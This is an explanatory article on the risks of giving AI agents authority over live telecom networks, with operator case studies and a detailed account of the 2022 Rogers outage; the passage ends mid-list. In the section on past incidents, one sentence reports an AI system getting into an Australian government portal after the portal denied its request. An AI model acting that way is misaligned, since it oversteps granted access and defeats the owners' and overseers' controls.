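# The safety of AI agents that can change telecom networks

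## What does it mean to give an AI agent control over a telecom network?

A telecom operator runs the equipment that carries its customers' phone calls, text messages and internet traffic. Much of the daily work is watching measurements, finding faults and editing settings, and operators have begun to give parts of it to AI agents. An agent here is a system built on a large language model that chooses several steps and carries them out with tools, with or without human approval. Some agents can only look things up. Others draft changes for an engineer to consider, and a few can alter equipment while customers are using it.

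A mistake in that equipment's settings can affect millions of people. In July 2022 a configuration error at the Canadian operator Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers, many of whom could not reach emergency services, according to *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which the consultancy Xona Partners wrote for the Canadian regulator. People made that error, but an agent with permission to change settings works on the same equipment.

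### From the phone to the internet

When someone opens a web page on a phone, the phone sends the request by radio to a nearby base station as packets, small blocks of data that each carry a destination address. Each of the base station's antennas serves an area called a cell. *Basic Architecture*, a chapter of the online textbook *5G Mobile Networks*, says that the base station sets up one or more tunnels between each active phone and the mobile core, a group of software functions that check the subscriber's account and manage the connection. The base station forwards both the user's data and the control messages that the phone and network exchange to keep the connection working.

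The operator's internal network of routers lies between the base station and the mobile core. Routers are devices that receive packets and pass each one on towards its destination. Distribution routers sit between the access layer, where customers connect, and the core routers, which gather traffic from the whole network. Packets travel from the mobile core through core routers to the internet.

A voice call on a 4G network travels as packets, like other data, and extra servers find the other phone and ring it. An emergency call must also cross the core routers to reach the separate network that serves the emergency call centre. If the core routers fail, the call fails, even if every radio mast is still transmitting and the phone shows a signal.

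A wrong setting can do the most harm in the core network, the central part that carries traffic for all of an operator's services. At Rogers, home broadband and landline traffic ran through the same core routers as mobile traffic. Xona Partners regards this as a normal design choice, common among large operators, that balances cost against performance. However, this design means that one fault can stop every service at once.

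Engineers usually work on routers remotely, over the management network, the connections that people and tools use to control equipment. The equipment sends back telemetry, which consists of measurements, logs and alarms. An agent uses the same management network and telemetry.

### Why a change on one router affects others

Every router keeps a forwarding table, which matches blocks of addresses to the next router on the path to them. Routers build these tables automatically from messages they exchange with one another, mostly using two protocols.

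Routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange routes between separate networks. APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026), a yearly review from the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, explains how it works. A router announces to a neighbour that it can reach some block of addresses. The neighbour compares this announcement with those it has stored from its other neighbours. If the new path is better, it enters the path in its own table and announces it to all its neighbours, with itself as the next hop, so each router's choice becomes an input to the next router's choice. When a path is withdrawn, the router falls back on the best remaining one or, if it has none, sends out a withdrawal. In January 2026, APNIC's measuring point at the edge of the internet recorded about 1,050,000 routes, announced by some 77,900 networks. These figures cover only IPv4, the older of the two address formats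 in use.

Within a single operator's network, routers commonly use Open Shortest Path First (OSPF). *OSPF Version 2* (Moy, 1998) specifies that every router holds an identical database describing the whole network. Each router sends a description of its own links to all the others, a process called flooding. Each router then runs the same calculation on the database to find the shortest path from itself to every destination. An operator can divide the network into areas that hide their internal layout from each other, which gives some protection against bad routing data.

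Some routers run both protocols and can copy routes from BGP into OSPF. OSPF then spreads those routes through the operator's entire network. The operator wants only a selected few there, not a million, so an engineer adds a filter to the router's configuration. If someone deletes the filter, a flood of routes can reach routers whose settings nobody has changed, which is how the Rogers outage began.

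Routers have a limited capacity to process BGP updates. APNIC explains that a router past that limit starts to queue them, so the information it passes on is out of date. If the queue grows long enough, the router may discard updates, and BGP has no periodic refresh to replace them. The router may then go on advertising destinations that have become unreachable. Worse, packets may circle between routers until they expire, which can saturate the links and cause further outages. BGP has no mechanism to dampen this instability, and APNIC sees a real prospect that the protocol would amplify it.

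The length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Deleting one line can matter more than adding a thousand. To judge an edit's effect, a person or program has to know how other routers will respond to it.

### How engineers make a change

Operators control this danger through a routine called change management. Staff in a network operations centre watch the live network day and night. An engineer who wants to alter it opens a change ticket, which records what will change, on which equipment, and when. The engineer attaches a method of procedure, which gives step-by-step instructions for the change, and a rollback plan for returning the equipment to its earlier configuration if something goes wrong.

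A change's risk score then determines how much review and testing it receives, so a low score removes other safeguards. Xona Partners found that at Rogers in 2022, a "Low" rating meant staff did not have to scrutinize the change further, seek higher approval or test it in a laboratory. The consultancy considers it good practice to treat any change to how BGP routes pass into OSPF as high risk and test it in a laboratory first. However, few laboratories closely reproduce the live network, let alone every fault that could occur in it.

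Engineers make the approved change during a maintenance window, a period scheduled for when an interruption would disturb the fewest customers, usually at night. Xona Partners advises operators to limit how many changes they make in one window. If the network fails after several changes are made together, engineers can't be sure which one to reverse.

Nearly all of this routine consists of written language, which makes language models an attractive tool for it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, points out that much of the context an engineer needs is in work orders, manuals, commit messages and handover notes. The information usually exists but is hard to find, because it is scattered across tools that use inconsistent names.

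### From scripts to agents

Network automation is much older than language models. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) begins its history around 1962, when AT&T opened a control centre in New York that showed the state of its long-distance network in one place. Threshold alarms and scripts followed. A basic script carries out steps that an engineer has fixed beforehand and does not check whether they worked. The paper calls this open-loop automation.

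A closed-loop system measures the network, decides what to change, makes the change and measures again to check the result, all without waiting for a person. An early NASA system polled network devices for their status, compared the answers with written rules, and could adjust selected parameters when a rule matched. Later systems used optimisation instead of rules. Google's B4 controller, for example, continually works out how to spread traffic over the company's links and applies the result itself, within a defined scope. Automatic changes to live networks are therefore not new, but in these older systems engineers decided in advance what the software would measure and which settings it could alter.

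AIOps is the broader term for using AI to detect, diagnose and repair faults in IT systems and networks. It includes many techniques that don't use a language model, such as statistical methods for spotting unusual patterns in logs.

In intent-based networking, an operator manages a network by stating intent, which Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues (2022) define in *Intent-Based Networking* as a set of goals that a network should meet and outcomes that it should deliver, stated "without specifying how to achieve or implement them". Their definitions come from the Internet Research Task Force and are not an internet standard, but they are useful for distinguishing intent from configuration and rules. For example, "Ensure VPN services have path protection at all times for all paths" is intent. It requires the private connections that the operator sells to always have a backup route, and the software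 has to work out how to provide it. An instruction to give a certain interface a certain address is configuration, while an instruction to raise an alert when a link passes some threshold is a rule.

Clemm and colleagues divide the work into two parts. Fulfilment translates the operator's goal into settings and applies them. Assurance then monitors the network and compares its behaviour with the goal, because a network can gradually stop meeting its goal, a problem they call intent drift. An inner loop corrects drift without human involvement, while in an outer loop a person reads the reports and revises the goal. Clemm and colleagues also warn that intent statements are ambiguous and leave much implicit, and that automation can amplify the resulting errors, so they want such systems to be able to contain errors and return to an earlier safe state.

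In 2022, the hard part was the first step, turning an operator's own words into something a machine could act on. Clemm and colleagues wrote that this would need further research. Language models can now do much of this translation. Agents differ from earlier automation in two ways: they can interpret free text, such as an engineer's request, a vendor's manual or last month's incident report, and they choose their own steps. Given a complaint about slow service, an agent may query one system, form a guess, query another, drop the guess and try a different tool, in an order that nobody specified in advance.

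Both abilities create problems that a script does not have. An engineer can read every step of a script before running it, but for an agent can see only the list of tools it may call, not the actions it will take. Text that used to only inform people can also now affect equipment, because the agent acts on what it reads. Bilal and colleagues note that a misread dashboard, an unclear manual or a vaguely worded goal can each lead to a change that affects service.

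Language-model agents don't necessarily hold more power than earlier automation. Zhang and colleagues compare systems on several separate scales, including the knowledge a system can draw on and its authority to act. A language-model assistant that drafts configuration changes scores higher than Google's B4 on knowledge but lower on authority, because B4 applies its own decisions, while someone else must apply the assistant's drafts. A system's authority is separate from how well it reasons, and operators set it by deciding which connections to build.

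### From a model's output to a changed router

A language model by itself produces only text. To make it an agent, developers give it descriptions of tools and run software that checks its output for requests to use them. Each request is text in a fixed format, containing the tool's name and the values to pass to it. The software runs the tool, which is an ordinary program with its own login and permissions, and adds the result to the model's input.

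A tool that can change the network often calls a controller, which is software that manages many devices and translates a general request into settings for each. The controller, or sometimes the tool itself, then sends those settings to the devices. *Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF)* (Enns, Bjorklund and colleagues, 2011) defines one standard way to do this, designed for use by programs. The client that sends the instructions can be a script or an application, and the device identifies it by an authenticated username. Nothing in an instruction shows whether a person, a script or a language model composed it. An operator who wants the device to treat an agent differently has to give the agent its own identity and attach access rules to that identity.

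NETCONF separates the running configuration, which governs the device at this moment, from a candidate configuration that a client can edit without any effect on traffic. Enns and colleagues recommend this order of work:

1. Lock the configuration, so that nobody else edits it in the meantime.
2. Save a copy of the running configuration as a checkpoint.
3. Load the new settings into the candidate and have the device validate them.
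4. Commit, which makes the candidate the running configuration. (A client can put a timer on the commit, so that the device reverts on its own unless the client confirms.)
5. Test that the device now does what the change was meant to achieve.
6. Make the change permanent.
7. Release the lock.

Not every device has a candidate configuration. On one without it, the new settings go straight into the running configuration and take effect.

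Validation in step 3 happens on one device, before the change is live. It can catch a malformed setting, but it may pass a well-formed command that deletes the wrong filter, because the harm appears on other routers. The tests in step 5 could reveal that harm. Enns and colleagues suggest checking that other machines still respond, comparing the routing table with the earlier one, and looking for signs that a new BGP neighbour is active, but they leave the choice of tests to whoever makes the change. If an agent is in charge of the change, it may also choose the tests.

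Changes that involve several devices are even harder. Some can safely succeed on one device and fail on another. If a router misses an update that tells it where to find a time server, the client can try again later. Others, such as a change to a customer's private network, must take effect on every device or on none, because a half-finished change causes failures later. Enns and colleagues judge it impractical to fully guarantee this across many devices. They advise taking all the locks and checkpoints first, then restoring every device if any step fails. This makes a half-finished change less likely but still possible.

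### Reading, proposing and executing

Take a cell beside a railway station that slows to a crawl at six every evening. Tilting its antenna further towards the ground would shrink the area it covers, and phones near the edge would connect to neighbouring cells instead. (The case is invented, but it involves the kinds of data and settings that operators work with.)

An agent with read-only access can fetch a congested cell's traffic counts, the load on neighbouring cells and old tickets about the site. It might report that commuters cause the congestion and that two neighbouring cells have room. If the report is wrong, the cell's antenna stays where it was, but an engineer loses an hour or follows a false lead.

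If the agent may also propose changes, it can draft a ticket to tilt the antenna down by two degrees, check specified measurements afterwards, and restore the old angle if they get worse. A person or a separate system still has to accept the ticket before the antenna moves. The risk is that the draft reads well but leaves something out. For example, it might not mention that a stretch of road at the edge of the cell could lose coverage because a hill blocks the neighbouring signals.

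An agent that is allowed to execute changes sends the new angle directly to the controller. Drivers on that road lose service, including emergency calls, before anyone has read the agent's reasoning. A closed loop might not detect the problem. If its measurements come mainly from phones that are still connected, the data leaves out the phones that lost service, and the cell looks healthier than before.

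Bilal and colleagues put the distinction into a short formula. They describe the authority of an agent at level k as

A_k = (T_read, T_write, G)

where T_read is the set of tools that only query, T_write the set that can change something, and G the set of gates that the agent cannot bypass, such as policy checks or human approval. They divide write authority further into proposing and executing, since a system may draft a change without permission to apply it. The formula has no term for the quality of the model. An operator can move the same model from reading to executing by adding one tool and removing one gate.

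The scale that Zhang and colleagues use for delegated authority includes steps in between. A system may need approval for each action, or it may handle routine cases within set limits and refer unusual ones to a person. For example, the station's agent could have permission to move the tilt one degree at a time, up to three degrees in total. At the top of the scale, the network governs itself within a declared domain. The TM Forum, an industry association, grades operators' autonomy from level 0 to level 5 for a similar purpose, though a single grade can hide large differences between parts of a network.

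There is less published evidence on AI agents that have more authority. Bilal and colleagues reviewed literature up to August 2026 and found 13 language-model systems that researchers or companies had tried on operational work in networks and cloud services. One only retrieved information, and seven used tools to analyse problems. The other five could draft changes or carry out actions within tight limits, and four of those were tested only in controlled settings. None of the 13 demonstrated broad closed-loop control with independent assurance, and no evaluation covered every step from proposing a change to checking it independently, carrying it out and rolling it back.

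The control that comes with permission to execute also depends on which equipment the agent may change. A bad antenna tilt angle harms service for the people around one station, but the same agent using the same tool on a distribution router could change the routes that every other router in the network relies on.

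## What do operators let agents do today?

At least one large operator already lets an AI agent change a live network without a person approving the change first. Deutsche Telekom put its RAN Guardian Agent into service in Germany in November 2025. The agent deals only with the radio access network (RAN), the base stations and antennas that connect phones. Its main job is to keep phones working where crowds gather, such as at Christmas markets.

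### Deutsche Telekom's agent for crowds

*Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* (Geelen, 2026) and an earlier launch announcement by Geelen describe RAN Guardian as several agents working in sequence. One agent scans online directories and social media for public events, estimates how many people will come and where, and checks the information it gathers. Another compares the expected traffic with the capacity of nearby antennas, monitors the load in real time and recommends a measure if a site is filling up. A third carries out the measure, for example by reallocating network resources or adjusting configurations, and records what happened. The system runs on Google's Gemini models. Geelen does not list the settings RAN Guardian may change or say by how much it may change them.

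People mostly supervise agents rather than take part in each decision. Ahmed Hafez, who heads network strategy and AI in networks at Deutsche Telekom, told an industry forum that the company is happy for agents to decide most actions, according to TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native* (2025). A human team reviews what the agents do and can stop them at any point. Hafez's main safeguard is to give an agent a finite list of safe actions. This rules out improvised commands, but an action that is harmless at one site may still cause harm at another, or when agents take it at a dozen sites at once.

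The performance figures all come from the company. In its first month, the agent triggered more than 100 remedial actions at Christmas markets without human intervention. During the Carnival season in February 2026, it identified about 130 events and parades, each with more than 10,000 expected visitors. The agent checked all 611 mobile sites serving these events beforehand and monitored most of them live. Only five sites, fewer than 1%, reached peak load, and the agent changed settings at those five.

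Geelen also reports that the agent has identified 237,000 events for 2026. "Event" here apparently means a public gathering rather than a network alarm or fault, since the example given is the Carnival parades. The figure therefore doesn't count repairs or configuration changes. It also depends heavily on what qualifies as an event. Fierce Network's *T-Mobile claims Level 4.5 autonomy with new AI-powered Dynamic CX* (2026) reports that T-Mobile US, in which Deutsche Telekom owns a majority share, listed only about 40,000 events for the whole United States in 2026.

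The claimed time saving is also unclear. Deutsche Telekom's 2026 announcement says the time needed to manage a major event fell from "hours to around a minute", an improvement of more than 95%. The launch announcement gave a fall from roughly an hour to a few minutes. The percentage fits either version, since cutting an hour to three minutes saves 95% and cutting two hours to one minute saves over 99%. Neither announcement specifies when timing starts, or whether managing an event includes checking that the adjustment helped. TelecomTV's *DT, Google Cloud expand agentic AI collaboration with MINDR* (2026) repeats the figures and attributes them to the operator.

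Deutsche Telekom's systems resolved roughly 70% of network incidents automatically in 2024, and the company wants to reach 90%, according to de Looper (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom’s OpenAI partnership has scaled from pilot to full production*. The RAN Guardian agent went live only in late 2025, so other automation must account for the 70%, and the figure doesn't show how much authority language-model agents hold.

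### From the antennas to the core

A video call can stutter because a cell is full, or because of a fault on the link behind the base station or in the core network. RAN Guardian covers only the first cause. Deutsche Telekom's newer system, MINDR (Multi-Agentic Intelligent Network Diagnostics & Remediation), is meant to follow a service across the cell, the link and the core network.

A central program coordinates specialised agents that collect data from each part of the network, link related symptoms and look for a common cause. Several agents assess each suspected cause together, to reduce false alarms. Deutsche Telekom's product sheet *MINDR* says they then "recommend or initiate corrective actions where appropriate", but doesn't specify when initiating is appropriate. The joint assessment probably helps with random slips, but it is weaker protection against a mistake that all the agents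 share, which is a real possibility when they all run on Gemini models and read the same telemetry.

By early 2026, Deutsche Telekom had tested MINDR and planned the first production releases for later that year. Arash Ashouriha, the company's head of technology innovation, said the system does more than observe the network in an interview for RCR Wireless News' *Deutsche Telekom puts AI focus on customer services, network operations*. Tomás (2026) reports in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* that by October the operator was extending its agents from the radio network to the whole network, while keeping human approval for critical changes.

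Human approval matters more here than at the Christmas markets because the agents can now act on the core network too. But the rule requires approval only for changes that a person or program has classed as critical. At Rogers, a mistaken "Low" risk rating exempted a change from further scrutiny and laboratory testing. If Deutsche Telekom's classification similarly underrated a critical change, the agent could make it without human approval.

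### May the agent execute, and on what?

Operators have announced many agents, but they use the word for anything from a search assistant to a system that reconfigures equipment. It's more useful to know whether an agent may execute changes, and on which equipment.

T-Mobile US does allow automatic execution, again at radio sites. Its Dynamic CX system made over 11,000 automated optimisations across 12 fan events during the 2026 soccer World Cup, according to T-Mobile's *How T‑Mobile Built a Network* (2026). That is more than 900 per event, too many for engineers to sensibly approve individually. T-Mobile's engineers monitored the network's performance instead. The company calls the system AI-powered but doesn't describe it as a language-model agent, so it may be an older kind of closed loop.

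Dynamic CX can also conflict with other automated systems, a problem that any operator running several of them will face. A separate T-Mobile program saves energy by powering down equipment at night, on the assumption that few people are using it. If a crowd gathers unexpectedly at midnight, Dynamic CX needs capacity that the energy program would switch off, a conflict that someone had to foresee. Ankur Kapoor, T-Mobile's chief network officer, told Fierce Network that the company built a module that checks actual traffic and lets Dynamic CX override the energy saving.

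In Australia, Telstra has tested an agent that acts on the servers running its network software. In a trial in a live environment with Red Hat, Dell and Cisco, the system detected an unplanned hardware outage and moved critical network applications to healthy machines in minutes instead of hours, according to Telstra (2026). Moving these applications is more consequential than adjusting an antenna, but the evidence is a single proof of concept, announced by the companies involved. Telstra is more conservative in daily operations, where it automates lower-risk, repeatable tasks first, Telstra executive Regan Ireland said in Fierce Network's *Telstra says network automation is something telcos 'have to earn'*. Ireland expects people will always take part in decisions about policy and complex exceptions.

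AT&T's agents mainly diagnose problems and propose solutions. *Bringing Agentic Power to Bear Across AT&T's Entire Business* (Markus, 2025) describes how they handle a network alert. One agent locates the problem from telemetry, pulls the log of recent changes, checks for known issues and opens a ticket. A second proposes a solution and writes code for it, and a third compiles a summary afterwards. An engineer watches throughout, and the process includes mandatory human checkpoints. AT&T's network agents also simulate the effects of configuration changes before anyone applies them, according to PYMNTS's *More Than Half of Telecoms Run AI Agents in Production*. The first production tool that AT&T built with its new agent software does carry out tasks itself, but those tasks are processing customers' service updates and synchronising data between systems.

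AT&T uses checkpoints because each agent in a chain could otherwise add an error rate of a few percentage points, Mobile World Live's *Operators call up agentic AI* reports. If each step had a 3% chance of error, errors were independent and nobody caught them, about 26% of ten-step runs would contain at least one error (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

Tomás (2026) reports in *Prioritise AI outcomes over agent numbers, says Orange* that Orange applies agents to 5G security, cloud operations, energy saving in the radio network and incident management, but does not report which of them may execute changes. The best-documented case is a proof of concept in which the agent only read data. To handle a complaint about poor service, it asked for the customer's phone number, queried the core network to find the cell the phone was using, checked the radio side, and then traced the fault to a link between the two. Philippe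 Ensarguet, Orange's vice president of software engineering, described this case in TM Forum's *Why Orange is treading carefully with agentic AI* and called the move to production "still quite a long journey". According to Orange's *Agentic AI* page, agents could cut the time to resolve incidents by 20% to 50%.

Of these operators, only Deutsche Telekom clearly describes a language-model agent that routinely makes changes to a live network. That agent works on radio sites and has a narrow purpose.

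### What a Level 4 claim covers

Operators like to express their progress as a level on the TM Forum's scale of autonomous networks. The scale covers five tasks, which Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* sets out: noticing what is going on in the network (awareness), working out the cause (analysis), choosing a response (decision), carrying it out (execution) and setting the goal that all of this serves (intent). 3GPP, the body that writes the standards for mobile networks, uses a similar scheme, which iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* reproduces. Roughly, the levels mean this:

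- **Level 0:** people do all five tasks, though they may use software tools.
- **Level 1:** software helps with awareness and execution. People still analyse, decide and set the goal.
- **Levels 2 and 3:** software takes over more of the work. By Level 3 it assists with decisions but still relies on human oversight.
- **Level 4:** software handles awareness, analysis, decision and execution. People and software share the setting of goals.
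- **Level 5:** software sets the goals as well, with no human intervention.

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 is large because the software begins to write rules that used to constrain it. In fault management, Level 3 software can already choose a repair for certain faults, but it follows control information that people have written. At Level 4, the software also generates that control information for certain scenarios, according to iTecSpec's *Generic autonomous network level*.

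Headlines about Level 4 autonomy tend to omit that it applies only "for certain scenarios". The method in TM Forum's *Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation Methodology v1.2.0 (IG1252)* (2023) can rate a whole network or only part of one, and an operator may reach Level 4 for saving energy at radio sites while its engineers still edit core routers by hand. Survey results differ greatly depending on whether the question covers the whole network or only parts of it. Only 6% of operators run highly autonomous networks, according to IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, whereas 20% of operators surveyed in Bain's *Accelerating autonomous networks* report Level 4 or 5 in select domains. Some of the gap may come from who answered, but it is also what one would expect if most Level 4 claims cover a few tasks. The TM Forum presented 37 certificates for progress towards Level 4 in November 2025 alone,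 but its own report describes this trend as occurring in specific domains, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*.

T-Mobile's rating of Dynamic CX shows how loosely people use the scale. Kapoor rated it Level 4.5 rather than Level 5 because its calendar captured a little over 95% of public events, and would rate it Level 5 at 99%. But Level 5 differs from Level 4 in how much control the software has over its own goals, and a more complete calendar would not change that.

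The scale is also limited as a guide to safety because it rates how much of a task people have handed over, not how much damage the task can do. Two Level 4 systems could differ enormously in blast radius, the share of equipment and customers that one bad change can harm. A high level also doesn't imply that a system uses a language model, since the definitions would fit a well-built rule-based controller equally well.

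### The case for autonomy and the reply

Operators say they want autonomy mainly to benefit their customers. In TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN*, 86% of respondents rated improving customer experience as a very important reason. The most concrete benefit is that problems could be fixed faster. A crowd at a parade may disperse before an engineer works out which cell is overloaded, so a fix that takes an hour is nearly worthless. An hour is also too long when a failed server is dropping calls.

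Telstra's network produces around 100 million events (alarms and status messages) a day, according to ADAPT's *How Telstra drives network leadership and product innovation with AI-powered resilience*. Without software, no human team could pick out the ones that need action. Equipment from different vendors also reports faults in different ways, so Telstra used a language model's tools to bring the data together. Hafez argues that operators could make their networks resilient without AI only by spending a great deal more.

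People misread procedures and skip steps, particularly late at night, and people made the mistake at Rogers. An agent would plausibly make fewer mistakes of this kind, but it might make different ones. Neither Deutsche Telekom nor T-Mobile compares its system's error rate with that of engineers doing the same work. Benchmark tests give some evidence on this, but they are not run on live networks.

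Ensarguet is the most useful sceptic because Orange is building agents too. Agents are non-deterministic, so the same input can lead to different actions on different days. In The Mobile Network's *Agentic AI is about the shift from intelligence to autonomy*, Ensarguet argues that this may be acceptable in research but is much harder to justify in a system that runs around the clock. Ensarguet says teams should assess how much damage an agent could do, and how to contain it, before they deploy anything, and thinks an ordinary script is enough for predictable, structured tasks. Security is another concern, because an agent that can troubleshoot from the customer's phone to the core is also a direct way into the core. In TelecomTV's *Agentic AI “not even a teenager”*, Ensarguet says the technology is very far from mature.

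The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ensarguet wants operators to move from assistance to supervised agents and then to autonomy within set bounds, earning trust at each stage, and Deutsche Telekom started with temporary crowds at radio sites. They disagree about how much success at radio sites should count towards trusting an agent elsewhere. It probably shouldn't count for very much. At a Christmas market, acting within a minute helps a lot and a mistake affects a few streets. In the core, acting that fast also means that a mistake can spread before anyone notices, and a record of well-tuned antennas doesn't show how an agent handles routing filters.

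### Has an agent already caused an outage?

Public information is a poor guide to whether agents have caused faults in operators' networks. An operator that announces a "configuration error" doesn't have to say whether a person, a script or an agent made it. Even the operator's own records may not show this if the agent was using an engineer's account. In reporting RAN Guardian's success, Geelen counts the actions it triggered, but not those that made service worse or that engineers had to reverse.

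Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, cites a case from outside telecoms in which an AI system got into an Australian government portal after the portal had denied its initial request. The same behaviour would be alarming in an agent with access to a telecom management network. Pearce describes telecom agents today as mostly analysing data, finding faults and recommending actions, while letting them carry out those actions is a longer-term ambition. The TM Forum is working on ways for operators to prove that an agent stayed within its limits. If most agents still can't carry out actions, that would largely explain any lack of incidents in telecoms so far.

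## How did one deleted filter take down Rogers in 2022?

By 8 July 2022, Rogers had completed five phases of a seven-phase upgrade of its core network without problems. Engineers began the sixth at 2:27 a.m. that day, when few customers were online, and at 4:43 they deleted a filter from the first of three distribution routers. The core started to fail within two minutes. By 4:58 the core routers could no longer process traffic, and more than 12 million customers lost service. Rogers took about 26 hours to restore it.

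The fullest public account is the report by Xona Partners, from which Rogers removed details it considers confidential. Rogers gave its own account in two sets of answers to the regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC). The accounts give the same trigger for the outage but differ on how carefully anyone had checked the change beforehand.

### Why deleting a filter let everything through

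The upgrade changed how Rogers's routers found its domain name servers, which translate web addresses like rogers.com into numerical ones. The distribution routers had been copying the old servers' addresses from BGP into OSPF through a filter. After the upgrade, the addresses of servers in Rogers's cloud infrastructure would go directly into OSPF, so the filter may well have looked redundant.

Staff deleted the filter deliberately. According to Xona Partners, they did it to clean up the routers' configuration files. Rogers (2022), answering follow-up questions that August, said the purpose was to prevent a "service degradation issue" and redacted the rest of the explanation.

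Deleting the filter was dangerous because the routers' standard configuration allowed internet routes to pass from BGP into OSPF. The filter had limited this to a few addresses. Without it, the routers began copying the full internet routing table into OSPF, which distributes the same information to every router, and the core routers ran out of processor capacity and memory. If the routers had blocked all routes by default, deleting the filter would have stopped the copying.

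Rogers had duplicate core equipment in different places and several paths across the country. Its technology chief told Canada's Competition Tribunal that these would not have prevented such an outage at any operator whose mobile and fixed services share a core (McKenzie, 2022, *Witness Statement of Ron McKenzie*). He was probably right about the duplicate equipment. It helps when one router breaks on its own, but here the spare routers received the same flood as the ones they were meant to replace. But Rogers could have stopped the flood more simply.

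### The missing limits

Other operators had made similar mistakes with BGP over the years, and the industry had developed protections against them. Xona Partners lists four:

- a limit on how much routing data a core router will accept
- a limit on how many BGP routes a distribution router may pass into OSPF
- manual and automated audits of any command that copies routes between the two protocols
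- automatic rollback to the previous configuration

One limit caps the routes a distribution router passes on, and the other caps the routes a core router accepts. Suppose a network normally carries 5,000 internal routes (an invented figure) and an engineer sets both limits at 10,000. A distribution router that lost its filter would stop passing on routes at 10,000, and if its limit failed, the core routers would still refuse the excess. Some addresses might become unreachable, but the core would keep running. Rogers's core routers had no such limit, and Xona Partners concludes that one could have prevented the failure.

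In its first answers to the regulator, Rogers (2022) instead emphasized differences between its routers, which came from two manufacturers with different approaches to overload. One design limits the routes that distribution routers present to the core, while the other relies on controls in the core routers. Rogers said the impact of these differences was "at the heart of the outage".

Xona Partners argues that the two makes of router were compatible. Operators around the world combine them, the best practices for combining them are well documented, and both handle OSPF well. But engineers have to know how each behaves by default, so Xona Partners treats the missing safeguards as an oversight by Rogers. This seems the better explanation, since Rogers later added overload protection to both its distribution and core routers. Still, Rogers's explanation suggests that such a gap can last for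 years when a team that looks after one set of routers assumes that the other set does the limiting.

### How a high-risk change became a low-risk one

Rogers confirmed that deleting the filter was part of the approved method of procedure, so the engineer who deleted it was following instructions. Because the mistake was in the plan, following the plan more carefully would not have helped.

Rogers rated the first change in the upgrade "High" risk, later ones "Medium", and the one that caused the outage "Low". The scoring algorithm lowered the risk rating because earlier changes had succeeded, although those successes are weak evidence about a step that does something new. Xona Partners faults the score for not reflecting that this change altered BGP policy at the edge of the network in a way that affected the core.

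Rogers's account conflicts with Xona Partners' finding that the low score exempted the change from further review and laboratory testing. Rogers told the regulator that testing, review and governance "remained at the highest level". It said it had tested the network design, that peers had reviewed the procedure, and that the change had passed a full technical and business review.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can test a network design without loading the exact edit onto a laboratory router that holds a full internet routing table, and Xona Partners lists limited laboratory testing of configuration settings among the failings it found. If Rogers's account is right, the failure is more worrying, because several groups of people reviewed and approved a plan containing the deletion that caused the outage.

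Rogers had also had a warning in April 2021, when a vendor's software upgrade cut off its mobile customers for almost 22 hours. Rogers then improved its procedures and strengthened the mobile network, but Xona Partners found that it had not fully extended those improvements to the core routers that failed in 2022.

### Fourteen hours to find the cause

| Time on 8 July (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
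| 4:43 | Engineers delete the filter from the first distribution router |
| 4:45 | The core begins to fail |
| 4:58 | The flood of routes exceeds the core routers' memory |
| 5:30 | The incident manager starts a conference call |
| 6:00 | Rogers's technology chief alerts the operators Bell and TELUS and warns of possible cyberattacks |
| 6:50 | Staff reach the network operations centre |
| 8:39 | Rogers notifies the companies that run the 9-1-1 emergency networks |
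| 8:54 | Rogers posts its first message to customers |
| About 19:00 | Engineers identify the cause |
| 20:32 | Rogers has restored service to a first group of subscribers |

Rogers reports that the engineer making the change lost connection to the network at 4:43 and could not close the ticket. Because Rogers's management network ran over the same core that had failed, staff could not reach the routers remotely to read their logs or reverse the edit. The network operations centre had no backup link through another operator, and Rogers had to send people to the equipment.

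Those people also struggled to talk to each other, because their phones and home internet came from Rogers. The company had agreements dating from 2015 to exchange SIM cards with Bell and TELUS for emergencies, but too few of its staff had the cards. Nearly five hours into the outage, Rogers sent more cards to remote sites, according to Xona Partners.

Rogers had made several configuration changes that night, and when the incident team began looking for the cause, it identified two tickets as possible causes. One was already marked "Completed – No Issues". The team focused at first on the core routers, where the failure was visible, rather than on the distribution routers that were flooding them. Without error logs from the failed machines, Rogers took about 14 hours to pinpoint the cause.

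Rogers then had to restart the network slowly, because some 10 million phones trying to register at once could have overwhelmed the mobile core and caused a second outage. It limited how fast phones could reconnect, a precaution it had learned from the 2021 outage. The CRTC's *Commission Letter adressed to Ted Woodhead* (2022) notes that many customers were still reporting interruptions on Monday 11 July, two days after Rogers's website described its systems as nearly fully operational.

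### Why phones stayed on a network that couldn't connect them

A phone that can't find its own operator's radio signal can normally make an emergency call over any other network in range. Rogers' base stations kept transmitting after the core failed, so many phones stayed attached to its radio network, which could not pass their calls on to 9-1-1.

Some calls got through because the older 2G and 3G networks could connect them when the core came back briefly, and some newer phones switched to another operator by themselves. Rogers estimates that its mobile customers completed roughly 60% of the usual daily number of 9-1-1 calls. This doesn't mean that 60% of attempts succeeded. Rogers redacted the number of failed mobile calls and has no figures for failed landline calls. Attempts are also hard to interpret because some people redialled and others called 9-1-1 just to test their phones.

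Rogers considered switching off its radio network to force phones onto other operators' signals. With the core down, it could not do this remotely, so staff would have had to visit the sites. Rogers told the regulator that turning everything back on would have added several hours to the outage. Callers could have removed their SIM cards or waited up to a minute for their phones to find another network, but Rogers did not tell them this at the time.

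Canadian authorities issued four emergency alerts that day, all in Saskatchewan, and the outage kept all of them from reaching phones on Rogers's network there. One concerned a dangerous person and the other three were tornado warnings.

Rogers has since signed emergency roaming agreements with other operators. An agreement alone doesn't solve the problem of a radio network that keeps running after the core network fails. The network has to signal that emergency calling is unavailable, and phones have to process that signal and search for another network. Xona Partners recommended testing this situation.

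### What Rogers repaired

According to Xona Partners, Rogers made these changes after the outage:

- It limited how many BGP routes can enter OSPF and how large the OSPF database can grow.
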